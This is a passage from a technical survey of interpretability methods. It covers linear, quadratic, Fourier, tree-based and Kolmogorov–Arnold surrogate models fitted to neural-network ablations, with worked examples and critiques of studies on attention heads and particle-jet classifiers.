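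The approach can also increase the error, as it did by 52% on IOI with Qwen2.5-7B. The heads measured exactly on each prompt were those with large estimates on that prompt, and a head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on the others. All of these results concern single-component effects. For Guided-AP, as for the HVP correction, nobody has yet shown that the errors in pairwise interactions recur in the same way.

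## Linear, quadratic and tree surrogates fitted to ablations

Guided-AP uses exact measurements to correct gradient estimates. Surrogate methods do without gradients and learn from the measurements alone:

1. Choose many random subsets of components.
2. Ablate each subset and record the output metric.
3. Fit a simpler function, the surrogate, that predicts the metric from the on/off switches.
4. Compare its predictions with the results of new random ablations.

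The surrogate's coefficients serve as scores for components and groups. The method works with any metric and any kind of ablation, but the coefficients depend on which subsets the researcher samples.

### COAR

Shah and colleagues use a weighted sum as the surrogate in COAR (component attribution via regression), their 2024 method. For one input and $m$ ablations, COAR chooses the constant $b$ and the weights $w_i$ that minimise

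$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(b + \sum_i w_i\,x_i^{(k)} - F(x^{(k)})\Big)^2 ,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the setting of the switches in ablation $k$. The weight $w_i$ is the predicted drop in the metric when component $i$ is off. For image classifiers, the metric is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, and ablation sets a component's weights to zero.

| Network | Components | Share ablated each time | Ablations |
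|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet | 82,944 weight-matrix rows | 5% | 200,000 |

On ResNet-18, predictions for new subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.74 with the measured results. The correlation fell to 0.70 when the new subsets contained 12.5% of the filters and to 0.68 at 15%. COAR also worked on language models. For GPT-2, with 64,512 components and simple stories as text, the correlation was 0.89 when 1% of the components were ablated and 0.83 when 5% were. For Phi-2 on yes/no reading questions, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.58.

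On ResNet-50 the correlation was 0.65, so the sums account for roughly 42% of the variation between ablations. Some of the unexplained variation could come from estimating so many weights with too few ablations. But on ResNet-18, using a fifth as many ablations lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65, which suggests that non-linearity is the main cause there.

The comparison with single ablations is better evidence of interaction. If the filters in ResNet-50 acted independently, the sum of their single effects would exactly predict the effect of every joint ablation, but the correlation between the two was only 0.34.

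Shah and colleagues also used the weights to edit networks. They added a blue square to some of a ResNet-18's training images so that it learned to label any image with the square as an airplane. They then compared the weights on ten images with and without the square, and ablated the 25 filters that stood out. Accuracy on images with the square rose from 37% to 84%, and accuracy on normal images changed by no more than one percentage point. This confirms that the weights can be used to find a useful set of filters, but not that each filter's weight is correct.

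### What a linear weight measures

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out what such a regression estimates. Their switches include or exclude training examples, but the mathematics is the same for components. If each switch is on independently with probability $p$, the best linear fit has the weights

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}_T\big[F(T\cup\{i\}) - F(T)\big],$$

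where $T$ is a random background drawn from the other components. This is the slope of the multilinear extension at the point where every switch equals $p$. COAR fixes the number of ablated components instead of drawing each switch independently, which makes little difference with thousands of components. A COAR weight for ResNet-50 therefore describes what a filter does in a network that is missing about 1,136 filters.

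Expanding around the intact model shows how the weights absorb interactions:

$$w_i = \big[F(\text{all on}) - F(i\text{ off})\big] - (1-p)\sum_{j\neq i} D_{ij} + \cdots,$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the finite interaction of $i$ and $j$ with everything else on. With 5% of the filters off, each weight includes 5% of the filter's interaction with each of the 22,719 others. If those interactions averaged only a thousandth of the filter's own effect, together they would still shift the weight by more than that effect.

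The table shows the formula applied to a pair in which either component suffices, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, and to a pair in which both are necessary, $x_1x_2$.

| | Weight of each, 5% ablated | Variance explained | Weight of each, 50% ablated | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5 | 67% |
| Both needed | 0.95 | 97% | 0.5 | 67% |

When half the components are off, redundancy and joint necessity produce identical weights and differ only in the constant $b$, so a researcher who reads only the weights can't tell them apart.

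### Good predictions with wrong weights

When each component is ablated independently with probability $p$, a component with weight $w$ contributes $w^2\,p(1-p)$ to the variance of the metric. A pair with an interaction of $c$ adds $c^2\,[p(1-p)]^2$ that no linear fit can explain. If 5% of components are ablated, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475, so an interaction as large as a component's weight produces about a twentieth as much variance. A linear fit can therefore predict the effects of random ablations well even when interactions are strong. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best linear fit is exactly the sum of such contributions from all pairs and larger groups.

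For example, suppose a network has 98 components that each add 1 to the metric, and two redundant ones, either of which is enough to add 10. With 5% of the components ablated, the best linear fit explains 95% of the variance. It gives each redundant component a weight of 0.5, which ranks them below all the others. It also predicts that ablating both will lower the metric by 1, when the actual drop is 10. Random test ablations would rarely reveal the error, because both components are off in only one ablation in 400.

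Many researchers fit the weights with LASSO, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets small ones to exactly zero. In this example, the weights of the two redundant components reach zero first as the penalty increases.

Saunshi and colleagues also offer a reason to expect good linear fits, based on noise stability. Draw a random setting $x$, then make a second setting $x'$ by keeping each switch with probability $\rho$ and redrawing it otherwise. The normalised stability is

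$$\bar h(\rho) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[F(x)\,F(x')]}{\mathbb{E}[F(x)^2]} .$$

The contribution of a group of $k$ components shrinks by a factor of $\rho^k$ between the two settings, so high stability means large groups matter little. The part of $\mathbb{E}[F^2]$ that the best linear fit leaves unexplained is at most $(1-\bar h)/(1-\rho^2)$. Stability exceeded 0.9 for about 44% of the 1,000 test examples and was low for examples near the decision boundary.

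That guarantee can be weak because $\mathbb{E}[F^2]$ includes the square of the metric's mean. With a small $\rho$, a stability of 0.9 limits the unexplained part to about 10% of the mean square. But if the metric has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, its mean square is 10, and 10% of that is 1, which is the metric's entire variance, so the linear fit could predict none of the changes between ablations. Their procedure for estimating the linear error before fitting may be more useful, since the number of samples it requires doesn't grow with the number of switches.

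### Adding pairwise terms

A quadratic surrogate gives each pair its own coefficient:

$$G(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\,x_i x_j .$$

A quadratic surrogate for 1,000 components has 500,501 coefficients, made up of one constant, 1,000 single coefficients and 499,500 pair coefficients. Triples would add another 166 million. Ordinary least squares needs at least as many ablations as coefficients, and the largest of the three vision experiments above used 200,000. Fitting all the pairs in a large network therefore requires extra assumptions, such as that most coefficients are zero.

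*Better Counterfactual Model Reasoning with Submodular Quadratic Component Models*, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, fits a quadratic surrogate by active learning, which uses earlier results to choose the next ablations. It reports higher accuracy than a linear surrogate with fewer samples. It scores a component by its discrete derivative, the predicted change from switching it on while the other switches stay at a given setting:

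$$G(x_i = 1) - G(x_i = 0) = w_i + \sum_{j\neq i} q_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The discrete derivative at the intact model is a better measure than $w_i$ alone, which is the predicted effect of component $i$ with every other component off. If the ablations left 95% of the components on, no sample came close to that setting. For the redundant pair, each $w_i$ is 1, but the discrete derivative at the intact model is 0, which is the correct effect of ablating one component.

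The paper also proposes making the surrogate submodular, meaning that a component never adds more when more of the others are on. For a quadratic surrogate, this requires every $q_{ij}$ to be zero or negative. Submodularity helps with choosing the best set of a fixed size. If adding components never lowers the predicted metric, picking them one at a time by largest gain achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement.

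However, the constraint rules out positive interactions. When half the switches are on, the closest submodular fit to $x_1x_2$ is $-\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, which has no interaction term. Pairs of IOI heads in which one feeds the other had mostly positive interactions, so a submodular surrogate would miss this pattern.

### The Fourier expansion

A different set of terms makes it easier to search for interactions. The Fourier expansion writes the metric as

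$$F(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,c_T, \qquad c_T = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(S),$$

where $S$ is the set of components that are on and $T$ runs over all groups. Each term has a fixed size and changes sign whenever one member of its group switches on or off.

For the redundant pair, $F$ is 0 with both components off and 1 otherwise:

| Group | Calculation, in the order neither, 1 only, 2 only, both | $c_T$ |
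|---|---|---|
| none | (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 | 3/4 |
| {1} | (0 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 | −1/4 |
| {2} | (0 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 | −1/4 |
| {1, 2} | (0 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 | −1/4 |

When both are on, each single term changes sign and the pair term keeps its sign, so the sum is ¾ + ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = 1, as it should be.

Multiplying $c_T$ by $(-2)^{|T|}$ gives the Banzhaf interaction index. Here the index is ½ for each component, the same as its linear weight at 50% ablation, and −1 for the pair, the same as its finite interaction. The variance of $F$ over all settings is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. Each of the three terms contributes 1/16, so the pair term accounts for a third of the variance.

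### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (*SPEX*, 2025) search for the large Fourier coefficients without listing every group. They assume that few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that these belong to small groups (low degree). They developed the method for words and image patches, but it also works with component switches.

SPEX starts with a structured set of 256 ablations. The Fourier transform of only these results produces 256 sums, each combining many coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, most sums contain at most one of them.

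The researcher must next identify the group that a large coefficient belongs to. Suppose the researcher repeats the 256 ablations with component 3's switch reversed in each. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains component 3 and stays the same otherwise. Testing every component this way would identify the group but require one repetition per component. SPEX instead reverses chosen sets of switches and decodes the pattern of signs with an error-correcting code, so the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the number of components.

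With the published settings, SPEX needs about 40,000 ablations for 1,000 switches and searches groups of up to about five. Earlier work used Möbius coefficients for a similar search, but Kang and colleagues report that it failed in practice because those coefficients amplify small measurement errors. SPEX can also fail if the metric has no sparse structure.

One SPEX case study uses a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SPEX found a strong interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". In a follow-up test described in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure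 rate close to zero. The test supports a joint effect, although it doesn't show that all four words are necessary.

### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needs fewer ablations because it relies on a third assumption, hierarchy. If a group has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In tests on movie reviews and captioned images, removing one member from a group with a large coefficient left a group that also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time.

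ProxySPEX ablates uniformly random subsets and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. A decision tree predicts the metric by checking whether particular components are on, one after another. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the remaining errors. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they usually split on a single component first and then on components that modify its effect.

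The Fourier coefficients can be computed directly from the trees. At a split on component $i$, let $v_{\text{off}}$ and $v_{\text{on}}$ be a group's coefficients in the branches where $i$ is off and on. The group's coefficient is then $(v_{\text{off}} + v_{\text{on}})/2$, and the coefficient for the group with $i$ added is $(v_{\text{off}} - v_{\text{on}})/2$.

For the redundant pair, a tree can split on component 1 first, predict 1 if it is on, and otherwise split on component 2. The split on component 2 has a constant of ½ and a coefficient of −½ for {2}. Combining that branch with the constant 1 gives a constant of ¾ and coefficients of −¼ for {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, the same values as in the table. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients of all the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in its text and image tests.

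In those two tests, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with 7 to 13 times fewer ablations, according to Butler and colleagues' conference poster. It is weaker on interactions without hierarchy. Its boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation where the only non-zero coefficients belonged to ten random groups of five. An XOR of components also lacks hierarchy, but an AND of three components has it, because all seven of its non-constant coefficients, including those for single components and pairs, are the same size.

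Shah and colleagues suggested trees and kernel methods as non-linear successors to COAR. A kernel surrogate predicts the result of a new ablation from its similarity to ablations already measured. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) found that a surrogate with a radial basis function kernel had a much lower error than a linear one. But the switches in that study select which training data an image classifier uses, so the result is only indirect evidence about components. Laatu and colleagues also object to COAR's additive assumption, and use a smooth, differentiable surrogate.

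### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from the MMLU benchmark. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately. Each group has 96 heads, and for each group they ran 5,000 random ablations, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They measured accuracy on the first 120 questions and kept the other 111 for testing.

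They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep when pruning, and compared the result with two alternatives. One kept the heads with the largest LASSO weights. The other tried 5,000 random subsets of the required size and kept the best. ProxySPEX had higher test accuracy than both in every comparison. The table shows how much of the surrogate's variance comes from linear effects and how much from interactions, along with the accuracy gains marked on the poster.

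| Layers | Linear | Within a layer | Across layers | Gain, 50% of heads kept | 66% kept | 83% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% | +11% | +2% | +4% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% | +6% | +1% | +5% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% | +1% | +3% | +3% |

Interactions account for a fifth of the variance in the first layers and about half in the last layers. Almost all of the increase comes from interactions between heads in the same layer, even though each group has 3,072 pairs of heads in different layers and only 1,488 within a layer. Butler and colleagues' 2026 overview reports that pruning can also raise accuracy above the full model's.

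The ablation procedure may have created some of the within-layer interaction. After setting heads to zero, Butler and colleagues scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, so keeping half the heads doubled the contribution of each remaining head. If a layer has two heads that each add 1 to the metric, the metric is 2 with both heads on, 2 with either one alone (because its output doubles) and 0 with neither, so two independent heads look redundant. The scaling was the same in all three groups, so it doesn't directly explain the increase with depth, but it could inflate every within-layer figure.

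The pruning results are encouraging but don't confirm the variance breakdown. The test set has 111 questions, so a 1% gain is about one question. The gain was also largest in the first layers, where the surrogate is most linear, and only 1% at the same level of pruning in the last layers, which had the most interaction. If the gains came mainly from modelling interactions, one might expect the opposite pattern.

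### Which subsets to ablate

The random ablations in the Llama study kept each head with probability ½, so they left an average of 48 of the 96 heads on, with a standard deviation of about 5. Keeping 83% of the heads, or 80, is more than six standard deviations above that average. The surrogate's predictions at that level are therefore extrapolations, and its interaction coefficients describe layers with about half their heads ablated.

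COAR's results also depend on the share of components ablated. Shah and colleagues fitted one set of surrogate weights for ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters ablated and another with 10% ablated. The weights fitted at 5% predicted the effects of small ablations better, while those fitted at 10% did better on large ones.

In a quadratic fit with independent switches, each pair coefficient is the pair's finite interaction averaged over the sampled backgrounds, so its sign can change with the ablation rate. In the earlier example where at least two of three components must be on, a pair's interaction is −1 when the third is on and +1 when it is off. The fitted coefficient is $1 - 2p$, which is −0.9 with 5% ablated, 0 with half ablated and +0.9 with 95% ablated. With half ablated, a linear fit explains 75% of the variance and adding pair terms doesn't improve it, even though every pair interacts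 in every background.

Ablating few components keeps the network close to normal but provides little information about pairs. With 5% of components ablated, both members of a given pair are off in about 250 of 100,000 ablations, compared with 25,000 when half are ablated. If the unexplained variation is the same, estimating a pair's coefficient to the same precision takes about 28 times as many ablations at 5% as at 50%. But ablating half the components isn't realistic in many networks, since removing 15% of a ResNet's filters causes a large drop in its accuracy.

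Weaker ablations are one compromise. Shah and colleagues also halved the activations in ResNet-18 instead of removing them, and the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablation shares between 1% and 40%. This fits the Taylor expansion, in which halving each change halves the linear terms but quarters the pair terms. The smaller pair terms also make interactions harder to detect.

A researcher who cares about a few components can ablate those half the time and the rest only rarely. The pair coefficients then describe how the chosen components interact in a nearly intact network, and every combination of those components still appears often enough to measure.

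## Kolmogorov–Arnold surrogates and their derivatives

A quadratic surrogate gives each pair of components one fixed interaction and leaves out interactions among larger groups. Boosted trees can include these, but their predictions change in steps, so their derivatives are zero almost everywhere. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is a smooth surrogate that can learn curved responses and interactions of any order. After fitting a KAN to the responses of the network being studied, a researcher can differentiate the KAN at a reference point to get interaction coefficients.

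### Splines on the edges and sums at the nodes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed the design as an alternative to the MLP. An MLP multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results at each neuron and applies a fixed activation function. A KAN learns a separate one-variable function for every edge (a connection between two nodes), and its nodes only add. With two layers, it computes

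$$z_q = \sum_p \phi_{qp}(x_p), \qquad G(x) = \sum_q \Phi_q(z_q),$$

where $p$ runs over the switches and $q$ over the hidden nodes. The inner functions $\phi_{qp}$ and the outer functions $\Phi_q$ are splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. The pieces are usually cubic. Liu and colleagues also add a fixed smooth curve to each spline, with a trainable weight.

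Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. Under this theorem, any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from one-variable functions and addition. But these one-variable functions can be jagged or even fractal, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a KAN with useful derivatives. Liu and colleagues stack more than two layers partly because a deeper network may be able to use smoother functions.

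### Where interaction arises in a KAN

To get the mixed derivative of a two-layer KAN, first differentiate with respect to $x_1$:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_1} = \sum_q \Phi_q'(z_q)\,\phi_{q1}'(x_1).$$

The slope $\phi_{q1}'(x_1)$ doesn't depend on $x_2$. Only $\Phi_q'(z_q)$ does, because $x_2$ moves $z_q$. Differentiating again gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = \sum_q \Phi_q''(z_q)\,\phi_{q1}'(x_1)\,\phi_{q2}'(x_2).$$

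A hidden node contributes to the interaction between two components only if the inner functions for both have nonzero slope and the outer function has a nonzero second derivative at the node's current value. Curvature in the inner functions affects only the diagonal of the Hessian. For a triple, the node's contribution is the outer function's third derivative multiplied by the slopes of the three inner functions.

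For example, when Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply $x$ and $y$, it used the identity $2xy = (x+y)^2 - (x^2+y^2)$. They also give a hand-built version based on $4xy = (x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2$. The table shows how much each hidden node contributes to the mixed derivative.

| Form of $xy$ | First node | Second node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12(x+y)^2 - \tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
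| $\tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The function is the same, so the total is too, but the nodes contribute different amounts to it. A researcher can therefore interpret the coefficient but not the surrogate's hidden nodes, which needn't correspond to anything in the original network.

A KAN with two inputs and one hidden node has the form $\Phi(\phi_1(x_1) + \phi_2(x_2))$. When $\Phi$ is increasing, applying its inverse to the output makes the effects additive, so the interaction is removable in Berrington de González and Cox's sense. In a physical example from Liu and colleagues, the relativistic sum of two velocities, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, equals $\tanh(\operatorname{artanh} u + \operatorname{artanh} v)$, so the velocities interact on the original scale but not on the $\operatorname{artanh}$ scale.

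A KAN needs far fewer coefficients than a quadratic surrogate. With 1,000 switches, 16 hidden nodes and eight coefficients per spline, it has about 128,000, compared with 500,501 for the quadratic. But pairs of components share hidden nodes, so their interactions can't all vary independently. If only 100 separate pairs of components interact, a two-layer KAN needs at least 100 hidden nodes to reproduce their interaction coefficients.

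For deeper KANs, *KANs need curvature* (Bagrow, 2026) derives the whole Hessian as a sum with one term per edge. Each term multiplies the edge's curvature by the output's sensitivity to that edge and by the edge's sensitivity to each of the two inputs. Edges in the first layer still add only to the diagonal. Terms that multiply curvatures from different layers first appear at third order.

### Replacing COAR's linear model

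Samy Mammeri and Christian Gagné apply this idea to a network's internal components in *High-order component attribution via Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, a paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Its abstract, published by the Montreal AI institute Mila, describes replacing COAR's weighted sum with a KAN fitted to each example's responses to perturbations. Mammeri and Gagné then approximate the KAN with a symbolic formula and treat the formula's mixed partial derivatives as interactions. They hope such formulas will also work with formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of a system.

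They report that, on standard image classifiers, the KAN predicted the effects of perturbations more accurately than a linear model and allowed them to extract higher-order interactions. They describe these results as preliminary. Better predictions are a reason to prefer the KAN for predicting the effects of ablations, but they don't show that its derivatives are accurate.

On/off perturbations cannot determine the surrogate's mixed derivative at the intact model, however much data is collected. In Shah and colleagues' design of COAR, every switch is either 0 or 1, so the data constrain each inner function only at those two values and leave its slope at 1 free. If both inner functions are $\phi(x) = x$, replacing each with $x^3$ leaves every on/off prediction the same, because $x$ and $x^3$ agree at 0 and 1. But each slope at 1 rises from 1 to 3, so the mixed derivative becomes nine times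 as large.

Partial ablations would constrain the slopes, but the intact model, with every switch at its maximum, would still lie at a corner of the sampled range. Splines tend to fit worst at such edges. Liu and colleagues found that as they refined the splines of one KAN, its test error shrank more slowly than their theory predicted, because a few samples had much larger errors. They think boundary effects were probably the cause. Sampling some switches slightly above 1, which exaggerates the normal activation relative to its replacement, would put the intact model inside the sampled range.

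### A good fit with bad derivatives

Even with suitable data, a surrogate can predict the metric accurately and still have the wrong derivatives. Suppose it equals the true function plus a small ripple:

$$G(x) = F(x) + 0.01\,\sin(20x_1)\,\sin(20x_2).$$

The prediction is never off by more than 0.01. The slope in either switch can be off by 0.2, and the mixed derivative has an error of

$$0.01 \cdot 20^2 \cos(20x_1)\cos(20x_2) = 4\cos(20x_1)\cos(20x_2),$$

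which reaches 4. If the true interaction is 1, the surrogate could report anything from −3 to 5. A similar ripple in three switches would change the third derivative by up to 80, since each extra order multiplies the error by 20.

The ripple would barely lower $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, which is the share of the output's variance that the surrogate explains. If the output has a standard deviation of 0.1, $R^2$ falls from 1 to about 0.9975.

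A KAN can make this error. The ripple equals $0.005\cos(20(x_1-x_2)) - 0.005\cos(20(x_1+x_2))$, so two hidden nodes with slightly wavy outer functions produce it exactly. However, a coarse spline with knots 0.4 apart has too few pieces to follow the ripple, which repeats every 0.31 units.

Finite interactions avoid most of the problem. A surrogate's finite interaction combines four predictions, so if each is within 0.01 of the truth, the interaction is within 0.04. It also doesn't depend on the surrogate's slopes, which on/off data don't constrain. A researcher studying complete ablation should therefore compute differences of the surrogate, not derivatives.

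### Smoothness penalties

Bagrow found that KANs often fit well while their splines oscillate strongly. The standard KAN penalty can't prevent this because it depends only on the average size of each edge's output, and a smooth curve and a wavy one can have the same average size.

He proposes penalising curvature directly. For evenly spaced cubic splines, the penalty is the sum of the squared second differences of neighbouring coefficients, plus a term for the fixed curve on each edge. He tested it on 14 physics equations and measured curvature as the squared second derivative, integrated along each edge and summed. The penalised KANs had the lowest curvature on all 14, and on 13 their error was at most twice the best model's. For Newton's law of gravitation, the unpenalised and penalised KANs had the same median error, 0.0022, but the unpenalised one had eight times as much curvature, so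 accuracy on outputs does not determine the shape of the splines.

Smoother edges should also give a smoother function, though the connection is loose. In a two-layer KAN, the interaction is the outer curvature multiplied by two inner slopes, and the penalty doesn't limit the slope of a straight spline. If both inner slopes are 10, they multiply the outer curvature by 100. Bagrow proves that, under certain assumptions, his penalty limits the average squared size of the whole Hessian, but the constant in the bound grows with the number of edges and the cube of the number of spline intervals.

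Limiting the size of the Hessian also doesn't limit its error. The penalty pushes the edge functions towards straight lines, and a KAN whose edges are all straight has no interactions. Strong smoothing therefore shrinks real interactions towards zero along with false ones. Choosing the penalty's strength by prediction error doesn't solve this, because models with very different second derivatives can give nearly the same predictions.

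A surrogate can also be trained on derivatives. *Approximation Rates in Besov Norms and Sample-Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes fitting a KAN with residual connections to the values and derivatives of a one-variable function. Training emphasized the derivatives more at the start, and the higher derivatives also converged to the correct ones. For a neural network, backpropagation computes the slopes with little compute. Fitting them would expose the ripple, which changes the slopes by up to 0.2 but the output by only 0.01.

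### Spline degree and grid size

As *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) notes, a spline of degree $k$ has $k-1$ continuous derivatives across its knots. A cubic spline therefore has a continuous second derivative, but its third derivative is constant between knots and can jump at each one. In a two-layer cubic KAN, triple coefficients depend on these third derivatives, so unlike pair coefficients, they can jump when a hidden node's value crosses a knot.

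Splines of higher degree would remove the jumps, but Liu and colleagues warn that they may oscillate too much and be harder to train. Refining the grid, which means using more and shorter intervals, is another option. If the target has a smooth KAN representation, their main theorem guarantees that there are splines of degree $k$ on $G$ intervals with

$$\text{error in derivatives up to order } m \;\le\; C\,G^{-(k+1)+m},$$

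where $C$ doesn't depend on $G$. For cubic splines, doubling $G$ divides the bound by 16 for the output, by 4 for second derivatives and by 2 for third derivatives. A grid that is fine enough for the output may therefore be much too coarse for triples.

The theorem establishes that good splines exist, but training on limited data may not find them. When Liu and colleagues trained one KAN on 1,000 samples, its test error fell until each spline had about 50 intervals, then rose as the network began to overfit. False ripples are most likely when a network overfits in this way.

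### Replacing splines with formulas

Mammeri and Gagné's symbolic step replaces the surrogate with a formula that can be differentiated exactly. In Liu and colleagues' standard procedure, the researcher tries familiar functions such as sine, exponential and logarithm on each edge, shifting and stretching each candidate $f$ into $c\,f(az+b)+d$ to fit the spline. Simple formulas remove small ripples and the jumps at knots. For data generated by $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$, the procedure recovered the correct formula, so its derivatives would also be correct. But a network's response to ablation may not have a simple formula.

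When a symbolic formula replaces a learned function in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), the choice of formula can determine the measured interactions. For example, a quadratic can match $e^z$ to within 0.001 on the interval from 0 to 0.5, but its third derivative is 0, while that of $e^z$ is between 1 and 1.65. If every outer function in a two-layer KAN is replaced by a quadratic, all triple interactions vanish. The formula's derivatives are exact, but they may depend on the list of candidate functions as much as on the network.

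Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, found this step fragile. Several formulas often fit one spline about equally well, so a different random seed can lead to a different choice. Early errors also distort the inputs to later edges. Sovrano and colleagues instead insert each candidate formula into the whole KAN, retrain briefly and keep the candidate that gives the lowest overall loss. This reduced the median test error by up to 99.8% when they varied seeds and settings. The selection still uses output error, so researchers should also check whether the interactions stay the same across seeds.

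### Interactions between particles in jets

In November 2026, Laatu and colleagues published the most detailed test of KAN derivatives so far. They studied networks that classify jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. A jet from a light quark or gluon has one main stream of particles, called a prong. A jet from a decaying Z boson has two, and one from a top quark has three.

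They compared two transformers. One uses ordinary attention, and the other, the Particle Transformer, also receives information about each pair of particles, including the angle between them. For each jet, they took these steps:

1. Perturb the particles' measured properties with Gaussian noise and record how the network's output logit shifts.
2. Fit a cubic KAN to 50,000 such perturbations. It has one input per particle (at most 32), hidden layers of 16 and 8 nodes, and five intervals per spline.
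3. Use 5,000 more perturbations to choose among three configurations, and 10,000 others to test the fit.
4. Compute the KAN's second and third mixed derivatives with no perturbation, at the intact jet.

They then tested whether the strongest interactions involve the particles that matter most physically. Their benchmark was the energy correlator, a standard measure of a jet's structure. A pair of particles contributes $z_i z_j \theta_{ij}$, where $z_i$ is a particle's share of the jet's momentum perpendicular to the beam and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two particles. A triple contributes the product of its three shares and three pairwise angles. In each jet, they took the 256 pairs or triples with the largest contributions and compared their ranking by contribution with their ranking by interaction coefficient.

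For pairs in two-prong jets, the rank correlation was about 0.3 for the Particle Transformer and about 0 for ordinary attention. For triples in three-prong jets, the correlation was weaker for both but still higher for the Particle Transformer. These are averages over 50 jets per class, from the most accurate eight-block network of each type. Laatu and colleagues conclude that the pairwise information built into the Particle Transformer aligns its interactions with the correlators.

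The study perturbs input particles rather than internal components. A mixed derivative between two particles combines the effects of every path through the network, so it can't identify which attention heads or neurons compare them. The study provides evidence about KANs as surrogates and about how these networks respond to their inputs, but attributing interactions to components would require perturbing the heads or neurons themselves.

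The benchmark also has weaknesses. A jet with 32 particles has 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, so the top 256 are about half of the pairs but only 5% of the triples. Comparing only the most extreme cases usually lowers a correlation, which could explain part of the weaker result for triples. The pair result could also arise without the network using angles. Pairs of particles with more momentum make larger correlator contributions, and their coefficients may also be larger if the network is simply more sensitive to such particles. Comparing pairs with similar values of $z_i z_j$ would separate the effects of momentum and angle.

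### Whether the surrogate's fit explains the contrast

The KANs fitted the Particle Transformer much better than they fitted deep networks with ordinary attention. The table gives the median $R^2$ on two-prong jets and the test accuracy of the best network at each depth.

| Blocks | $R^2$, ordinary attention | $R^2$, Particle Transformer | Accuracy, ordinary attention | Accuracy, Particle Transformer |
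|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 54.2% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 0.866 | 0.998 | 77.7% | 82.2% |
| 8 | 0.852 | 0.990 | 81.9% | 82.8% |

At eight blocks, the medians across the three kinds of jet were 0.85 to 0.88 for ordinary attention and about 0.99 for the Particle Transformer. The means for ordinary attention were lower, at 0.73 to 0.78, so the KANs fitted some jets very badly. Inaccurate surrogates give noisy coefficients, which push a rank correlation towards 0, so the low correlation for ordinary attention could come from the surrogate rather than the network.

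A surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.85 may have captured no interactions. If linear terms explain 85% of the variance in the output's response to small perturbations, a surrogate that fits only those terms would reach 0.85 with every mixed derivative equal to zero. Even 0.99 is reassuring only if interactions account for much more than 1% of the variance. Laatu and colleagues don't report how well a linear surrogate does or how wide the Gaussian perturbations were. Narrower perturbations make the response closer to linear, so a high $R^2$ is easier to reach.

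The results at other depths fit this explanation. Laatu and colleagues found that adding blocks lowered the alignment with the correlators for ordinary attention but left it steady for the Particle Transformer. The surrogate's fit follows the same pattern. They infer that depth doesn't help a network learn higher-order structure, but their surrogates may have become worse at detecting it. They also mention anomalous behaviour in the depth comparison for two-prong Z jets, the same kind of jet that gave the correlation of 0.3.

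The contrast may still be real, since the Particle Transformer receives pairwise angles directly, which makes stronger alignment plausible. The reported fits are also pooled over 20 networks at each depth, whereas the main correlations come from one network of each type, and the KANs may have fitted those two networks better or worse than the median. The comparison at two blocks would be fairer because the median $R^2$ is at least 0.995 for both architectures and all three kinds of jet, although the architectures still differ in accuracy. At eight blocks, restricting the analysis to jets with similar $R^2$ would help.

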